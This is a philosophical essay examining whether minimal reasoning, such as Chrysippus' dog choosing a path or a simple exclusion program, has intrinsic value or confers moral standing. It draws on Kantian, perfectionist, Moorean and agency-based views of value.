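In the fourth step, Korsgaard moves from the value of a good will to the value of the capacity for choice, on the ground that a good will is that capacity perfected. Kahn notes that many find this suspect, since a perfect thing and an ordinary thing of the same kind do not generally have the same value. The step is relevant to a defense of minimal reasoning because it extends value from reason at its best to a capacity that people often use badly, which raises the question of whether value might also extend to dogs.

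### From conferring value to having it

Even if rational choice makes our ends good, it is not clear why rational choice should itself be good. A referee, for example, can award points without having any. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, quotes John Skorupski's complaint that the argument would need "contagious magic" to show that we are important. Skorupski asks whether there might be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless. *Rational Nature as the Source of Value* (2005) defends the claim that rational nature is the source of other values, but concedes that it is not obvious what being a source of value means.

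Stern tries to make the step plausible by imagining someone who thinks her own life is utterly worthless. Such a person seems to have no reason to eat a piece of cake, because eating it is not good in itself and it does not seem worthwhile to benefit something worthless. This reasoning is fairly convincing for cake but less so when the end is someone else's good, since a mother who thinks herself worthless can still see every reason to feed her child.

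Korsgaard used to argue that whatever is the condition of all value must itself be valuable. She now asks what it is to value a person. We show that we value a friend mainly by treating what she chooses, and what is in her interest, as worth promoting or at least respecting. So someone who pursues her own ends simply because they matter to her is already valuing herself. The referee is not a counterexample to this argument, because awarding points to a team is not a way of valuing referees.

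The new answer gets us from conferring value to valuing ourselves, but that doesn't show that we are valuable, since people also value things that have no value. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard inferred directly that we are valuable from the claim that we find ourselves valuable. She defended this by comparing value with colour: someone who looks at choosers from outside will not find the value they see in themselves, just as someone who opens a person's skull will not find the colours that person sees. In her view, we can see that value only from the inside.

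Stern thinks this type of argument can succeed if we already reject realism about value and want to show only that agents must value themselves. But he points out that Satan also chooses ends, so the same reasoning would lead Satan to conclude that his devilish nature is valuable. Stern therefore prefers a version in which agents must value themselves *as rational agents*, which may avoid the problem because it gives them no reason to value the rest of their nature.

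If Korsgaard is right, it is misleading to ask, in Moore's way, whether a universe containing only a small reasoning program would be better than an empty one. In her theory value depends on valuing, and nobody in that universe would value anything. Rational nature could still have fundamental value as defined earlier, because value that comes from an act of valuing need not come from the *value* of anything else. But we could not discover this value in an inference just by examining the inference closely.

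### Why the argument leaves out the dog and the program

The regress starts from a choice that the chooser takes to be justified. According to Korsgaard, only human beings can consider the grounds of their actions and decide whether they are good enough to act on. An antelope facing a lion's attack knows to run, but it does not know that it *has a reason* to run. Likewise, Chrysippus' dog may work out which way the hare went, but it does not consider whether the hare is worth chasing. It reasons about how to reach its end without endorsing that end, so the first step of the argument does not apply to it.

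The exclusion program is even further from meeting this condition, since it has no end it could endorse or reject. The robot at least pursues a scent, but it does so because a programmer wrote the code that way, and nothing in the code compares following the scent with doing anything else.

None of this shows that the dog's inference is worthless, because the argument does not apply to the dog. The second step is a more serious problem for the claim that the inference has value in itself. If nothing is good independently of beings who value things, and only reflective beings can take their ends to be good, then the dog's inference has value only if a reflective being confers it. A Kantian who accepts this cannot simply add minimal reasoning to the things that have fundamental value.

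Korsgaard denies that reflection makes human beings superior. John Stuart Mill claimed that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, and she asks for whom it would be better. A pig loves rooting around in straw and would get nothing out of poetry, so its life is not missing anything without poetry. Similarly, a dog has no defect just because it does not question its ends. But not questioning them may still leave the dog without the kind of worth that Kant had in mind.

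Whether the dog could have even a small share of that worth depends on a distinction Korsgaard draws between two ways of valuing humanity. We could regard it as a valuable *property*, like intelligence, which people can protect and develop, or as a *standing*, like citizenship, which gives people the right to do certain things. Someone can prize her own intelligence without caring about anyone else's, but a citizen who claims a vote because she is a citizen must accept that other citizens have one too. Korsgaard thinks Kant mainly meant a standing. This explains why we have to respect the choices of others, each of whom has, so to speak, a vote on what happens.

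She does not apply the distinction to minimal reasoning, but it seems to matter a great deal there. If rational nature is a valuable property, a little of it might have a little value, whereas if it is a standing, a little of it may bring nothing. For example, a foreign visitor who can read the ballot paper has an ability that voters need, but this does not entitle him to part of a vote. The interpretation that strengthens Korsgaard's argument for human beings therefore makes the argument harder to extend by degrees to the dog.

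### Extending the argument to animals

Korsgaard nevertheless holds that we have duties to animals, and she derives them from the same act of choice. Kahn distinguishes two versions of her argument. In the weaker version, many of the interests we treat as good when we choose, such as avoiding pain, are interests we have as animals, so consistency requires us to respect the same interests in a hen. In the stronger version, the self on which we confer value is the one for whom things can be good or bad. This is an animal self, so we are committed to treating all animals as ends in themselves.

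In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard supports the extension by distinguishing how a choice binds us from what guides it. Once we have made a choice, it binds us. Someone who decides to write a book has to work on it even on days when she does not feel like it, and she expects others not to interfere. Only rational beings can bind themselves and others like this. But something also has to guide the choice. We could in principle choose anything, but we mostly choose what is good for us and for those we love, such as food, comfort and the welfare of our children. In doing so, we treat the good of a creature that has a good as worth pursuing. Korsgaard argues that this claim need not be only about rational beings, even though only they make it.

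If the extension works, Chrysippus' dog is an end in itself, but not because it reasons, so a dog that has never reasoned by elimination has the same status. The program could have this status only if something could be good for it in the relevant sense, which Korsgaard distinguishes from the functional good of a machine in working order.

Kahn thinks that the extension fails because we could just as consistently value our animal nature only *as the animal nature of rational beings*. Someone with this attitude could care about her own pain and be indifferent to a hen's without contradicting herself.

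Korsgaard has given two replies. The first is that nobody could sincerely hold such an attitude. Suppose you are about to lose your rational nature, and you can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. Could you really say that the torture won't matter? The second is that nothing in the argument gives us a reason to value our animal nature in such a restricted way.

Kahn answers the first reply partly by reporting how his students respond to a similar case by Bernard Williams, in which someone will wipe their brains clean and then torture them. Only a handful think that they should be afraid. This is weak evidence, because the students may believe that they have nothing to fear for themselves, since the victim would no longer be them, and still think that the torture would be terrible. Kahn's second answer is stronger. Many people care what happens to their corpses without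 thinking that corpses in general are ends in themselves, so even someone who minds about the later torture may mind because the body is hers. Kahn adds that the widespread acceptance of factory farming suggests that many people value animal nature selectively.

His third answer uses the original argument against its extension. Korsgaard concluded that rational choice is the condition of all other goodness. On that view, animal interests are good only if a rational being chooses them, so we should expect the restricted attitude.

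Korsgaard's distinction between making a claim and being its subject helps with this last answer. A law against cruelty can protect animals even though only members of parliament can pass it. But parliament could also have passed a narrower law. Kahn's objection therefore shows that rational choosers *may* treat the good of every animal as an end, but that the act of choosing doesn't by itself require them to. Garthoff adds that some choosers might not endorse even their own pleasure, since Stoic, Buddhist and Christian traditions of self-denial rank such goods very low.

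### Cholbi's second kind of good

Another way to include animals is to deny that everything else gets its value from the rational will. Cholbi argues that Kant was wrong to sort all goods into the unconditioned good of a good will and goods that depend on it, because animal welfare fits neither group. When a cheetah hunts gazelles and defends its territory, its life is going well, and no fact about anyone's will makes this more or less good. Cholbi concludes that animal welfare is a final good whose value derives from nothing else, and that we have a direct duty to promote it.

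The duty is "imperfect", meaning we must make animal welfare one of our ends but need not promote it at every opportunity. Animal welfare also has a "price" rather than a "dignity", so we may sacrifice some of it for the sake of more, for instance by sterilising animals or controlling the number of predators, in ways that would be wrong with human beings. If a hungry bear attacks a child, we may shoot the bear.

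Cholbi's independent good is welfare, so he gives no direct support to the value of the dog's reasoning, but his method could be applied to that reasoning. Kant called talents of mind conditionally good because a bad will can misuse them, and a dog has no will that could be bad in Kant's sense. Perhaps the dog's inference, like its welfare, falls outside Kant's scheme. But Cholbi stresses that animal welfare is not a tool for our purposes, while an inference usually is a tool for the dog and often for the huntsman as well. Cholbi also admits that he has no positive argument that a good of this kind creates duties, beyond the thought that we ought to respond appropriately to what is good. Someone who made the same claim for minimal reasoning would also have to convince people that it is good at all, whereas hardly anyone doubts that an animal's flourishing is good.

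### Wood's fragments of rational nature

Wood's is the most promising Kantian proposal for a defender of minimal reasoning, because he keeps reason as the source of value and still tries to include beings that have only part of it. Kant's formula requires us to respect humanity "in your own person or in the person of any other". Wood calls this restriction the *personification principle* and proposes to drop it. We would still have to treat humanity always as an end, but respecting persons would no longer be the only way to do so.

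Garthoff explains how respect for rational nature can extend to animals. Many animals have what Wood calls "recognizable fragments" of rationality, including desire and preference, and they feel pain and frustration when their desires go unfulfilled. These capacities are not enough for rationality, but they are part of its "infrastructure". Treating them as worthless would show contempt for rational nature, so respect for reason requires us to respect its fragments wherever they occur.

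Wood has a reason for the change that does not depend on animals. Infants, people with severe mental disabilities and people who are temporarily incapacitated are not persons in Kant's demanding sense, so the formula as it stands gives them no protection, although Kant himself believed that human beings without full reason have moral standing. The change also improves on Kant's explanation of why cruelty to animals is wrong, because Wood appeals to the animal's capacities rather than to what cruelty does to the cruel person's character. Even so, he says that our obligations are "in regard to" animals and reserves "toward" for our obligations to rational beings.

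On this view, the value of a fragment derives from the value of the complete rational nature it is related to. If Wood is right, a dog's desires deserve respect for what they are, but only because full reason has a value of its own.

Garthoff's main objection to Wood is that this relation to rational nature need not give something value where rational nature is absent. Americans who value the interstate highways because they make travel efficient must also value the bridges that carry them, but they need not value a bridge that no road connects to the system. Similarly, desire may be valuable where it supports a rational life and have no such value in a sheep. Garthoff adds that embodiment may be just as essential to human rationality as desire is, yet nobody concludes that respect for reason requires us to respect the embodiment of mountains or stuffed animals.

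In *Kantian Ethics* (2008), Wood denied that this worry has any force, although Garthoff finds the details of his response unclear. A defender could point out that we value highways as a means, whereas fragments of things we value for their own sake can have value too. Most of Sappho's poems survive only in scraps, yet people treasure even a single line. The line has some of what makes a complete poem good, whereas an isolated bridge does nothing to speed up traffic.

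This reply is attractive, but it applies only to fragments that are small amounts of reason, as a line of verse is a small amount of a poem. Embodiment supports reason but isn't a small amount of it, so the reply rightly excludes the mountains. It may also exclude desire, which for Kant is largely something reason judges rather than part of the judging. The fragment that most resembles reason is a bit of actual reasoning, such as the dog's elimination of two paths.

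Wood's examples are animals and human beings, so we have to infer what his view implies for programs. The exclusion program applies a rule of logic without error. If its letters stood for anything, it would have an inferential fragment of rational nature that a sheep may well lack. The case is stronger for the robot, because its states plausibly do stand for something. But neither the program nor the robot clearly has the desire and preference that Wood names, and neither feels frustration when things go wrong. The sheep and the robot thus seem to have different fragments of rational nature.

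Wood could say that any fragment earns some respect. The robot would then earn some, but so might many other things, because reasoning also requires storing information and comparing things, and a coin-sorting machine compares things. Garthoff notes that Wood does not intend every necessary condition of rationality to be enough for moral standing. Wood therefore needs a principle for selecting the fragments that count. The obvious principle is that a fragment counts only if it is a capacity through which a creature can suffer or be frustrated. That would include the sheep and exclude the robot, but it would no longer be clear why these capacities must be fragments of *reason* to matter.

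### Precaution

A Kantian might argue from our uncertainty about which animals have full rational nature, rather than from the value of its fragments. James Rocha has made a precautionary case for treating animals as minimally rational. Such a case generally rests on the idea that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If we respect an animal that turns out not to be rational, we lose some meat or convenience. If we use a rational being as a mere thing, we do what the formula of humanity forbids above all. Korsgaard points out that Kant also allowed for uncertainty about people. He thought that we can never be sure of anyone's fundamental moral disposition, and that we may not treat people as mere means just because we suppose they have bad characters.

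The experiments with chimpanzees give us some reason to apply this argument to them. A chimpanzee that gives up its belief when a stone falls out of the rattling box might be considering its reasons for that belief, and we cannot rule out that it sometimes does the same with its aims. Dogs give us less reason for caution, and bees less still. But the argument needs a lower limit on probability. If dignity really has no equivalent, even a one-in-a-million chance that a thermostat has it would outweigh any amount of convenience.

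The limit is easier to find in short programs. We can read the robot's code and see that nothing in it evaluates the robot's ends, so if respect depends on that ability, there is little doubt that the robot is not owed it. We may still be unsure whether the Kantians have set the right standard, but that uncertainty is about ethics, and studying the robot more closely will not reduce it.

### Garthoff's case for consciousness

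Garthoff agrees with the Kantians that rational capacities are special, but his reason does not involve a regress. He takes Scrabble as his example. An enthusiast wants to know all the English words that contain a Q but no U. This knowledge is useless to almost everyone else, yet she is not making a mistake when she values it for its own sake. The best explanation, Garthoff argues, is that by adopting a worthwhile aim, a person can give it a final value that it would not otherwise have. Beings who can do this merit *respect*, a stable disposition not to coerce, deceive or destroy them. (The step from sustaining value to meriting respect is again the one that needs most support, and Garthoff acknowledges that it is controversial.)

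Garthoff, however, holds that moral standing comes from consciousness. Every person has reasons to promote her own well-being. Conditions can also be good or bad for pianos and hurricanes, but the fact that warm currents are good for a hurricane gives nobody a reason to warm the sea. Garthoff explains this difference by saying that a person's well-being matters because she is conscious, so the well-being of every conscious animal must matter too. He proposes a "formula of consciousness", on which we must treat consciousness, like humanity, always as an end and never merely as a means.

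Garthoff considers life the most serious rival source of value. Richard Kraut describes a child who plans to burn down a forest just to destroy it, and argues that the harm to the trees is one reason to stop him. But Kraut also thinks that helping plants for their own sake is never worth the effort, because we always have better things to do. Garthoff replies that the child also has better things to do, and that this is a stronger reason against the fire than any harm to the trees. We are disturbed by the child's state of mind, and would be just as disturbed if he were smashing a doll or a beautiful rock formation.

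Garthoff distinguishes two levels of moral standing. All conscious individuals merit concern, and those that are also rational merit respect. Any rational agents without consciousness, which he suggests some collective agents might be, merit neither. Wood argued that fragments of reason matter morally, but Garthoff rejects a parallel argument for consciousness. A being with only a "fragment" of consciousness, such as an ability to move in response to its surroundings, has no standing. Chrysippus' dog therefore merits concern whether or not it reasons, and the robot would merit neither concern nor respect even if it reasoned far better than the dog.

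This fits most people's judgements, but the comparison with pianos and hurricanes does not establish all of it. Pianos and hurricanes lack consciousness, but they also lack goals and information about the world, so a criterion that required a being to reason in pursuit of its goals would separate persons from pianos equally well. A newborn baby in pain is better evidence against that criterion, because the pain matters even though the baby may not be inferring anything. This case shows that minimal reasoning is not *necessary* for moral standing. To show that it is not *sufficient*, Garthoff would need a case in which something reasons without being conscious, and people's intuitions about such cases are much less settled.

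His conclusion also concerns only moral standing. Even if the robot merits no concern, the way it rules out two paths on a cold morning could still be slightly good in itself, as the rock formation might be.

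## Whether reasoning is good in itself or only when directed at something good

Perfectionism is the ethical theory most likely to imply that the robot's ruling out two paths has some value. In *Perfectionism*, Thomas Hurka (1993) defines it broadly as the view that we act rightly when we do the most we can to promote things that are objectively good for human beings, such as knowledge, achievement and close relationships. These goods make a life better regardless of any pleasure they bring or whether anyone wants them. The main rival considered here is the view that reasoning is good only when it responds to something else that is good. The two views agree about most human thinking, so very simple cases help distinguish them.

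### Knowledge, achievement and evidence

In the first of his Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) treats knowledge and achievement as parallel goods. Someone who knows something has made her mind match the world, and someone who achieves something has made the world match her mind. Both involve reason. To know that the hare took the third path, a creature must believe it because of evidence that makes it, say, 95% probable. For catching the hare to be an achievement, the creature must choose its means because of how likely they are to work. Hurka thinks that basing a belief on evidence exercises rationality even without conscious reasoning, as long as one holds the belief *because* one has reason to.

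This comes close to minimal reasoning, but it requires more than reliability. A good thermometer is nearly always right, but Hurka doubts that thermometers make the world any better, or at least much better.

By these standards, a dog that misses one trail in ten can meet the test for achievement more easily than the test for knowledge. After two blank sniffs, the chance that the hare took the third path is about 83%, short of the 95% needed for knowledge. In an example that Hurka adapts from Gwen Bradford, a sprinter is one of three equal favourites in an Olympic final, runs as well as possible and wins. That is surely an achievement, although the chance of winning was only 0.3. It counts because the runner chose the means with about the best chance available, and that chance was not negligible. Running down the third path easily passes this test, provided the dog chose that path because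 it offered the best chance.

### Scoring the dog, the program and a plan

Some knowledge and achievements are trivial, such as knowing how many blades of grass a lawn has or tying a shoelace. In the second lecture, Hurka (2024) updates two measures of significance from his earlier book. One is *extent*, meaning how many objects, times and places a belief or aim concerns. The other is how much the belief or aim *organises*. A belief scores higher if its owner has used it to explain many other truths, and an aim scores higher if its owner has achieved many other aims as means to it. Both measures are formal, meaning they concern the size and structure of a belief or aim and not its subject, so a difficult game can score well.

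Hurka adds that value cannot rise in proportion to extent, because knowing a law of physics would then be incredibly more valuable than knowing a particular fact. Each addition must count for less, and there must be an upper limit. Here is a toy formula with these features:

score = 10 × x/(x + 100) + 20 × y/(y + 20)

In the formula, x is the number of things the belief or aim concerns, and y is the number of other beliefs or aims it explains or organises. The x part always stays below 10 and the y part below 20, because Hurka suspects that organisation matters more.

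| Case | x | y | Extent | Organisation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program prints C, and its letters stand for nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program prints C, and its letters stand for paths | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dog concludes that the hare took the third path | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Doctor plans to vaccinate a valley | 900 | 60 | 9 | 15 | 24 |

The dog's conclusion concerns three paths and a hare. It also explains two things the dog has noticed, the lack of scent on each of the other paths. If the dog does not make that connection, the conclusion's score drops to 0.4. The doctor's plan concerns 900 people and organises 60 smaller aims, from ordering needles to hiring a boat. It scores eleven times as much as the dog's conclusion, but that ratio is meaningless because the constants are arbitrary. Any measure that rises with both x and y will still put the four cases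 in the same order.

The less a belief concerns and explains, the closer its score gets to zero, but only a state that is not about anything scores exactly zero. One could avoid such tiny values by setting a threshold. A threshold of 1, for example, would exclude the program but not the dog. Hurka understands the appeal of this. He recalls being asked in a job interview at Harvard whether it is good in itself to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island, and admits that he could have answered better. But he rejects thresholds because a huge number of states just below the line would together be worth less than a single state just above it. He prefers to give trivial knowledge a minimal value, and points out that pursuing it will almost always get in the way of something better.

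So a perfectionist like Hurka should say that if the dog or the robot really believes something on evidence, that is slightly good. The exclusion program scores 0 or 0.4 depending on whether its letters stand for anything, which is not an ethical question.

### Perfectionism without human nature

A narrower kind of perfectionism derives the goods from an account of human nature. On this view, people should develop what is essential to being human, and reason is central to that. This gives no direct support to the claim that reasoning is good in a dog or a program. The theory might be extended so that each thing should develop its own nature, but smelling may be more central to a dog's nature than inferring. And if a program is good when it does what is essential to it, then a thermostat is good when it switches the heater on, so reasoning has no special place in the extended theory.

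The narrower theory also makes it doubtful that reasoning has fundamental value, even in people. If reasoning is good because it develops human nature, its value derives from the value of that development.

Hurka relies less on human nature in the lectures. He supports the measure of extent partly by saying that people can think about the distant past and faraway objects while other animals cannot, and that these powers are distinctive of us and impressive. That is a reason to rank human thinking above the dog's, but it gives us little reason to value the dog's. His other argument is more useful to a defender of minimal reasoning. If knowledge is good because it matches a mind to the world, then the more of the world a mind matches, the better. This argument is not restricted to human minds, but it does require a mind. Hurka is also describing what makes a *life* better, and it is not obvious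 that the robot has a life to improve.

### Regan's argument from agency

Regan thinks it is a mistake to look for ultimate value in reason itself. He argued this at length in "The Value of Rational Nature" (2002), and *How to Be a Moorean* gives another argument, which starts from what it takes to be an agent. Creatures first had drives, and then desires, which are roughly drives plus consciousness. When desires conflict, a creature can settle the conflict through further desires about its desires. It can then rank its aims, drop some and make the rest consistent, but Regan thinks it is still only a very complex mechanism for producing behaviour. To be an agent, it must at least sometimes ask whether its highest desires, or its desires as a whole, are worth acting on. Another desire cannot answer that question, because the same question arises about the new desire. So agents need a standard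 independent of what they want, and Regan takes Moore's "good" to be that standard.

Regan does not claim that science could detect a standard of what is good. He argues that anyone who acts has to assume there is one, and he denies that a belief held for practical purposes is inferior to other beliefs. Kant saw the same problem but put ultimate value in rational nature. Regan thinks this leaves out half of what Plato understood, which is that reason is a power directed towards the good.

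The argument shows at most that reasoning needs an aim, and reasoning could need an aim and still have value of its own. A climber needs a mountain, but the climbing may be good in itself, as well as the view. Reasoning could even be one of the independent goods that agents discover when they ask what is worth doing.

Regan leaves it off the list because of Moore's account of what is good. Moore thought that it is good to contemplate beautiful things with admiration, and that admiring anything good is a further good. If a nurse's sympathy for her patients is good, loving her for it is good too, and so is admiring a friend who notices it. Moore doesn't include knowledge in itself among these goods, but thinks it matters because admiring something beautiful is better when the thing exists and the admirer knows that it does. Regan agrees, as long as "beautiful" covers everything from a virtuous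 character to the basic laws of physics.

This account gives the doctor's planning some value in itself. She chooses to vaccinate people because she sees their health as worth protecting, so she favours something good, and her choice is valuable even if the vaccine fails. The dog wants the hare but does not see catching it as good in this sense, so its inference gets no value at all from this source.

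Moore's account offers another explanation of the slight approval we feel for a neat inference. He defined a beautiful thing as one that it is good to contemplate with admiration. The dog's inference might be beautiful in this sense. A person's enjoyment of how neatly the dog worked it out would then be good, but the inference would be worth nothing when nobody was watching.

### Valuing an end without valuing choice

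Reasoning about how to get something might still commit the reasoner to valuing the ability to do so. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that everyone who acts for a purpose must value her own freedom as a necessary good. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, tests this claim on Zeke, an imaginary worshipper whose only purpose is to perform the rituals that the god Baal has commanded.

If Baal wants followers who worship him freely, Zeke has to value his own freedom to worship. But if Baal cares only that certain bodies take up certain postures at certain times, Zeke will be content for the priests to move his body by sending signals to electrodes in his brain. He may even prefer this, because his own will is sometimes weak and the priests never lapse in attention.

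The example is convincing against Gewirth, and it applies even more clearly to the dog. A dog that wants the hare need not value working out where the hare went, and would be just as happy if someone led it there. But this concerns only what Zeke and the dog are committed to *valuing*. Perhaps, as a perfectionist would say, Zeke loses something valuable when the priests take over, even though he does not care.

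### Caretakers of value

Woodward (2024), in *Caretakers of value*, reaches a view like Regan's by asking which kind of rationality makes someone a person. He doubts that it is mastery of deductive logic, because most people are very bad at logic and those who use it nearly always do so for some further intellectual purpose. Aristotle thought the best use of reason was to contemplate the truth with fascination, not to make as many inferences as possible. Kant thought it was to act as morality requires. Woodward argues that both were describing an appropriate response to something valuable. He concludes that the rationality that makes someone a person is the kind that responds to value "comprehendingly, autonomously, and appropriately".

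A perfectly rational being would have three groups of capacities. She would know what is valuable for its own sake and the right response to it, such as awe, protection or promotion. She would also feel drawn to it, since someone who feels no attraction to a good has not fully grasped that it is good. And she would choose her response freely. Woodward imagines a creature that always treats valuable things in the right way, but automatically, and he denies that it takes care of anything.

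Even the simplest animal mind that Woodward describes can learn by association, feel hunger and fear, and behave in ways that suit its situation. The more advanced "Mammalian Mind" can also hold information in memory and consider alternatives, the abilities Chrysippus' dog needs at the fork. Woodward still thinks that people differ from animals in kind, because only people have the potential to become rational in his sense. The robot can learn and control its actions, but as far as we know it feels nothing, and it resembles the creature that does the right thing automatically.

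Woodward's point about logic is a weaker argument about value than it seems. People nearly always cook in order to eat, but cooking well might still be good in itself. Woodward also shows only that logical skill is not what makes someone a person, and it could still have a little value even so.

### Organic unities

Under Moore's principle of organic unities, the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. In Hurka's example, two states worth 5 each on their own may be worth 15 together when they stand in the right relation. Both sides can use the principle to explain why clever planning seems admirable in a doctor but makes a swindler worse.

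Suppose that protecting the valley's health is worth 10 and ruining its pensioners is worth −10, and that clever planning makes the first case worth 14 and the second −14. Someone who gives reasoning no value of its own can say that combining it with a good end adds 4 and combining it with a bad end subtracts 4. A perfectionist who thinks the reasoning is worth 1 can say that the first combination adds 3 and the second subtracts 5:

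10 + 1 + 3 = 14, and −10 + 1 − 5 = −14.

Both accounts give the same totals, so our judgements about doctors and swindlers cannot show which is right. It would also be hard to settle the matter by asking where the extra value is. Hurka says that it could belong to the parts or to the whole, and that nothing substantive depends on this. But the location does matter for the value of reasoning, because if the extra value belongs to the parts, the reasoning itself could have some of it, though only when directed at a good end. The more promising approach is to look at reasoning whose end is neither good nor bad.

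### A valid inference from worthless premises

Suppose a man reads in his horoscope that his lucky number is 3, 5 or 8. The next day he reads that it is neither 3 nor 5, and he concludes that it is 8. His inference is valid, but his premises are worthless, because nobody has a lucky number and horoscopes are no evidence of one. Regan would have no reason to find anything good here, and on Woodward's account the man is not responding to anything of value.

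If a man concludes from his horoscopes that his number is 8, a perfectionist cannot count his conclusion as a justified belief. Hurka sees some value in a scientist's carefully developing a theory that fits the evidence and turns out to be false. But the scientist, unlike this man, had evidence. The best defence of the man's reasoning is that he has grasped one truth, that his number is 8 if his horoscopes are right, and that grasping it has some value, though very little.

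This reply works for the man but not for the exclusion program, which reaches C from its messages without representing any "if". Someone who wants to include the program has to say that the valid step is good even when nothing grasps that it is valid. It is then hard to explain why the step is better than the reliable rise of the mercury in Hurka's thermometer.

### An invalid inference that reaches a truth

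A hasty dog tracking a hare comes to three paths. It sniffs only the first, finds no scent and runs down the third, where the hare happens to be. Its conclusion is true, but it has not ruled out the second path. If truth and justification are worth 5 each, it gets 5 for truth. A careful dog sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent and takes the third, but the hare has crossed a stream and gone down the first. This dog's conclusion is false but justified, so it also gets 5. Hurka tentatively thinks that justification alone is worth more than truth alone, in which case the careful dog did better than the hasty one.

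On Hurka's account, a justified true belief is knowledge only if what makes it true also helps to explain the evidence for it. Suppose the hare ran a little way down each of the first two paths, came back and took the third, and someone then hosed the first two clean. A careful dog would be justified and right in believing that the hare took the third path. But the hose, not the hare's route, would explain why the dog found no scent on the other two, so it would get 10 rather than 15.

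On Regan's view, how someone comes to find something good matters less. An astronomer might make an arithmetic error, point her telescope at the wrong part of the sky as a result, and find a beautiful comet. She now knows the comet is there and can admire it, and her error doesn't make that knowledge or admiration less valuable. A perfectionist will answer that her discovery would have been even better if a correct calculation had led her to it. Many people would agree, although they may be thinking about how much credit she deserves.

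The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* describes an instrumental conception of rationality, on which a belief is rational just in case it appropriately promotes an epistemic goal, such as believing truths. If reasoning has no other value, good reasoning is valuable only as a means to truth. The unlucky careful dog is important to the perfectionist because it reached no truth, so if its thinking was good at all, the good did not come from the result. An instrumentalist can reply that we approve of the dog's method because it usually works, and the example alone cannot rule this out.

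### Endless trivial theorems

Suppose a program prints 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 2 = 3, then 1 + 3 = 4, and never stops. If every truth were worth the same small amount, leaving it running would eventually do more good than curing a disease. This doesn't follow if reason has to respond to something valuable, because the program does not admire or care about anything it prints.

The perfectionist can reply that the program probably has no beliefs, but a person who recited the same sums would raise the same problem. Hurka also faces a version of it because infinitely many truths follow trivially from any truth we know. He answers by dividing truths into a large but finite number of kinds. After the first truth of a kind, each further one adds either no value or an amount that falls rapidly towards zero.

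The total value depends on how quickly the value of each further sum falls. If the first sum is worth 1 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, an endless series is worth no more than 2. But if the second is worth 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on, the total reaches about 14 after a million sums and keeps growing without limit, although each further sum adds very little.

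The perfectionist also needs the division into kinds to measure organisation. A few axioms imply all these sums, so someone who derived a million of them would have a belief with a million others below it. The toy formula would give that almost the full 20 points, nearly as much as the doctor's whole plan. If the million sums count as about two, the score falls to 1.8.

Hurka accepts that the kinds may not be given by nature, and that the division may reflect a judgement that it is better to know a greater variety of truths. Regan could see this as a concession, since the perfectionist now needs a view about what is worth knowing before counting. But the concession is small, because variety is still a formal feature and doesn't determine which subjects matter. Regan himself suggests that variety might make the universe better, which would explain why a second Gutenberg Bible is worth less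 than the first. The remaining disagreement about the endless program is whether its output is worth 0 or at most 2, and few people have intuitions precise enough to settle this.

### Truth as one of the goods

The answer depends largely on whether truth is one of the goods that reason responds to. Regan denies that knowledge has value as such, while Woodward speaks of knowing everything that is valuable for its own sake without settling here whether that includes truth. If it does, the careful dog was responding to something good when it used the evidence to decide where to run, and so was the robot. But neither understood that truth is good, and minimal reasoning by definition does not include a grasp of reasons as reasons. On Woodward's view, their response would therefore lack the comprehension that makes it rational. The dog does at least care where the hare is, unlike the robot, whose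 code gives it nothing to care about.

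## Whether pursuing goals without feeling gives a system interests

When the scent-tracking robot rules out the right path on a cold day, it fails to get where it was heading. If this failure is bad *for the robot*, and not only for whoever built it, the robot has interests, and interests may be enough for moral standing. On this argument, the robot's inference matters because it serves a goal that the robot can reach or fail to reach, so the inference need not be good in itself.

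Philosophers call a being a *welfare subject* if its life can go better or worse for it. The argument that the robot is one, and therefore counts morally, has four steps:

1. Getting what one wants is good for one, and failing to get it is bad.
2. To want something is to have a state that, together with one's information, produces behaviour that tends to bring that thing about.
3. The robot has such a state, since it turns its readings into movements towards its target.
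4. Anything for which things can go well or badly has moral standing.

The first step comes from the desire-fulfilment theory of welfare, one of the main theories of what makes a life go well. On the full theory, welfare consists entirely in getting what one desires, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that this is one good among others. The second step is a *thin* account of desire, which describes a desire only by what it does, leaving out how it feels. Many philosophers of mind accept something like it.

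### Kagan's case for agency

Shelly Kagan defends a view of this kind in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). According to Sebo's review, Kagan distinguishes standing from status, which is how much or in what way a being counts. Kagan holds that sentience and agency are each sufficient for standing. By agency he means having preferences, in the thin sense, and acting on them.

Kagan imagines a being whose whole mental life is a single experience of the colour blue. He doubts that it counts morally, but finds it much easier to believe that it would if it also preferred to see blue. Ladak (2023), in *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, explains the underlying idea that interests count when they "matter to" the being that has them. The being still sees blue after we add the preference, so the case shows at most that experience without preference is not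 enough for a being to count morally.

Kagan imagines a planet of robots that make art, form friendships and raise families but, according to our best science, experience nothing. A scientist catches a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up, begs him to stop and angrily insists that her child is not a mere thing. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to cut up the small robot.

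Ladak objects that the story is so moving that it is hard to tell whether we are responding to the robots' agency. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, helps by comparing the robots with companies. Several philosophers argue that a company can have beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members, so companies seem to be agents in Kagan's sense too. Yet breaking up a company does not seem to us anything like cutting up the small robot. Mogensen thinks the difference is emotion, since the robots protest, plead and get angry. He shares Kagan's intuition about the child but takes it to support standing only for agents with emotions. The scent-tracking robot never pleads for anything, so the story gives us little reason to think it has standing.

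### Delon and Wilcox on agency

In *Agential value*, a 2023 symposium paper, Delon tries to explain how agency could contribute to welfare without sentience. On his account, some events are good for an agent because they promote its aims, and others because they involve exercising its agency, as planning, exploring and playing do. An agent can have one of these goods without the other. If someone carries a lost robot to its target, the robot's aim is achieved without any reasoning. If the robot instead reasons well all morning but never arrives, it has exercised whatever agency it has without achieving its aim. Only the good of exercising agency would make reasoning itself good for the reasoner, so this part of Delon's view is the most relevant to a defence of minimal reasoning.

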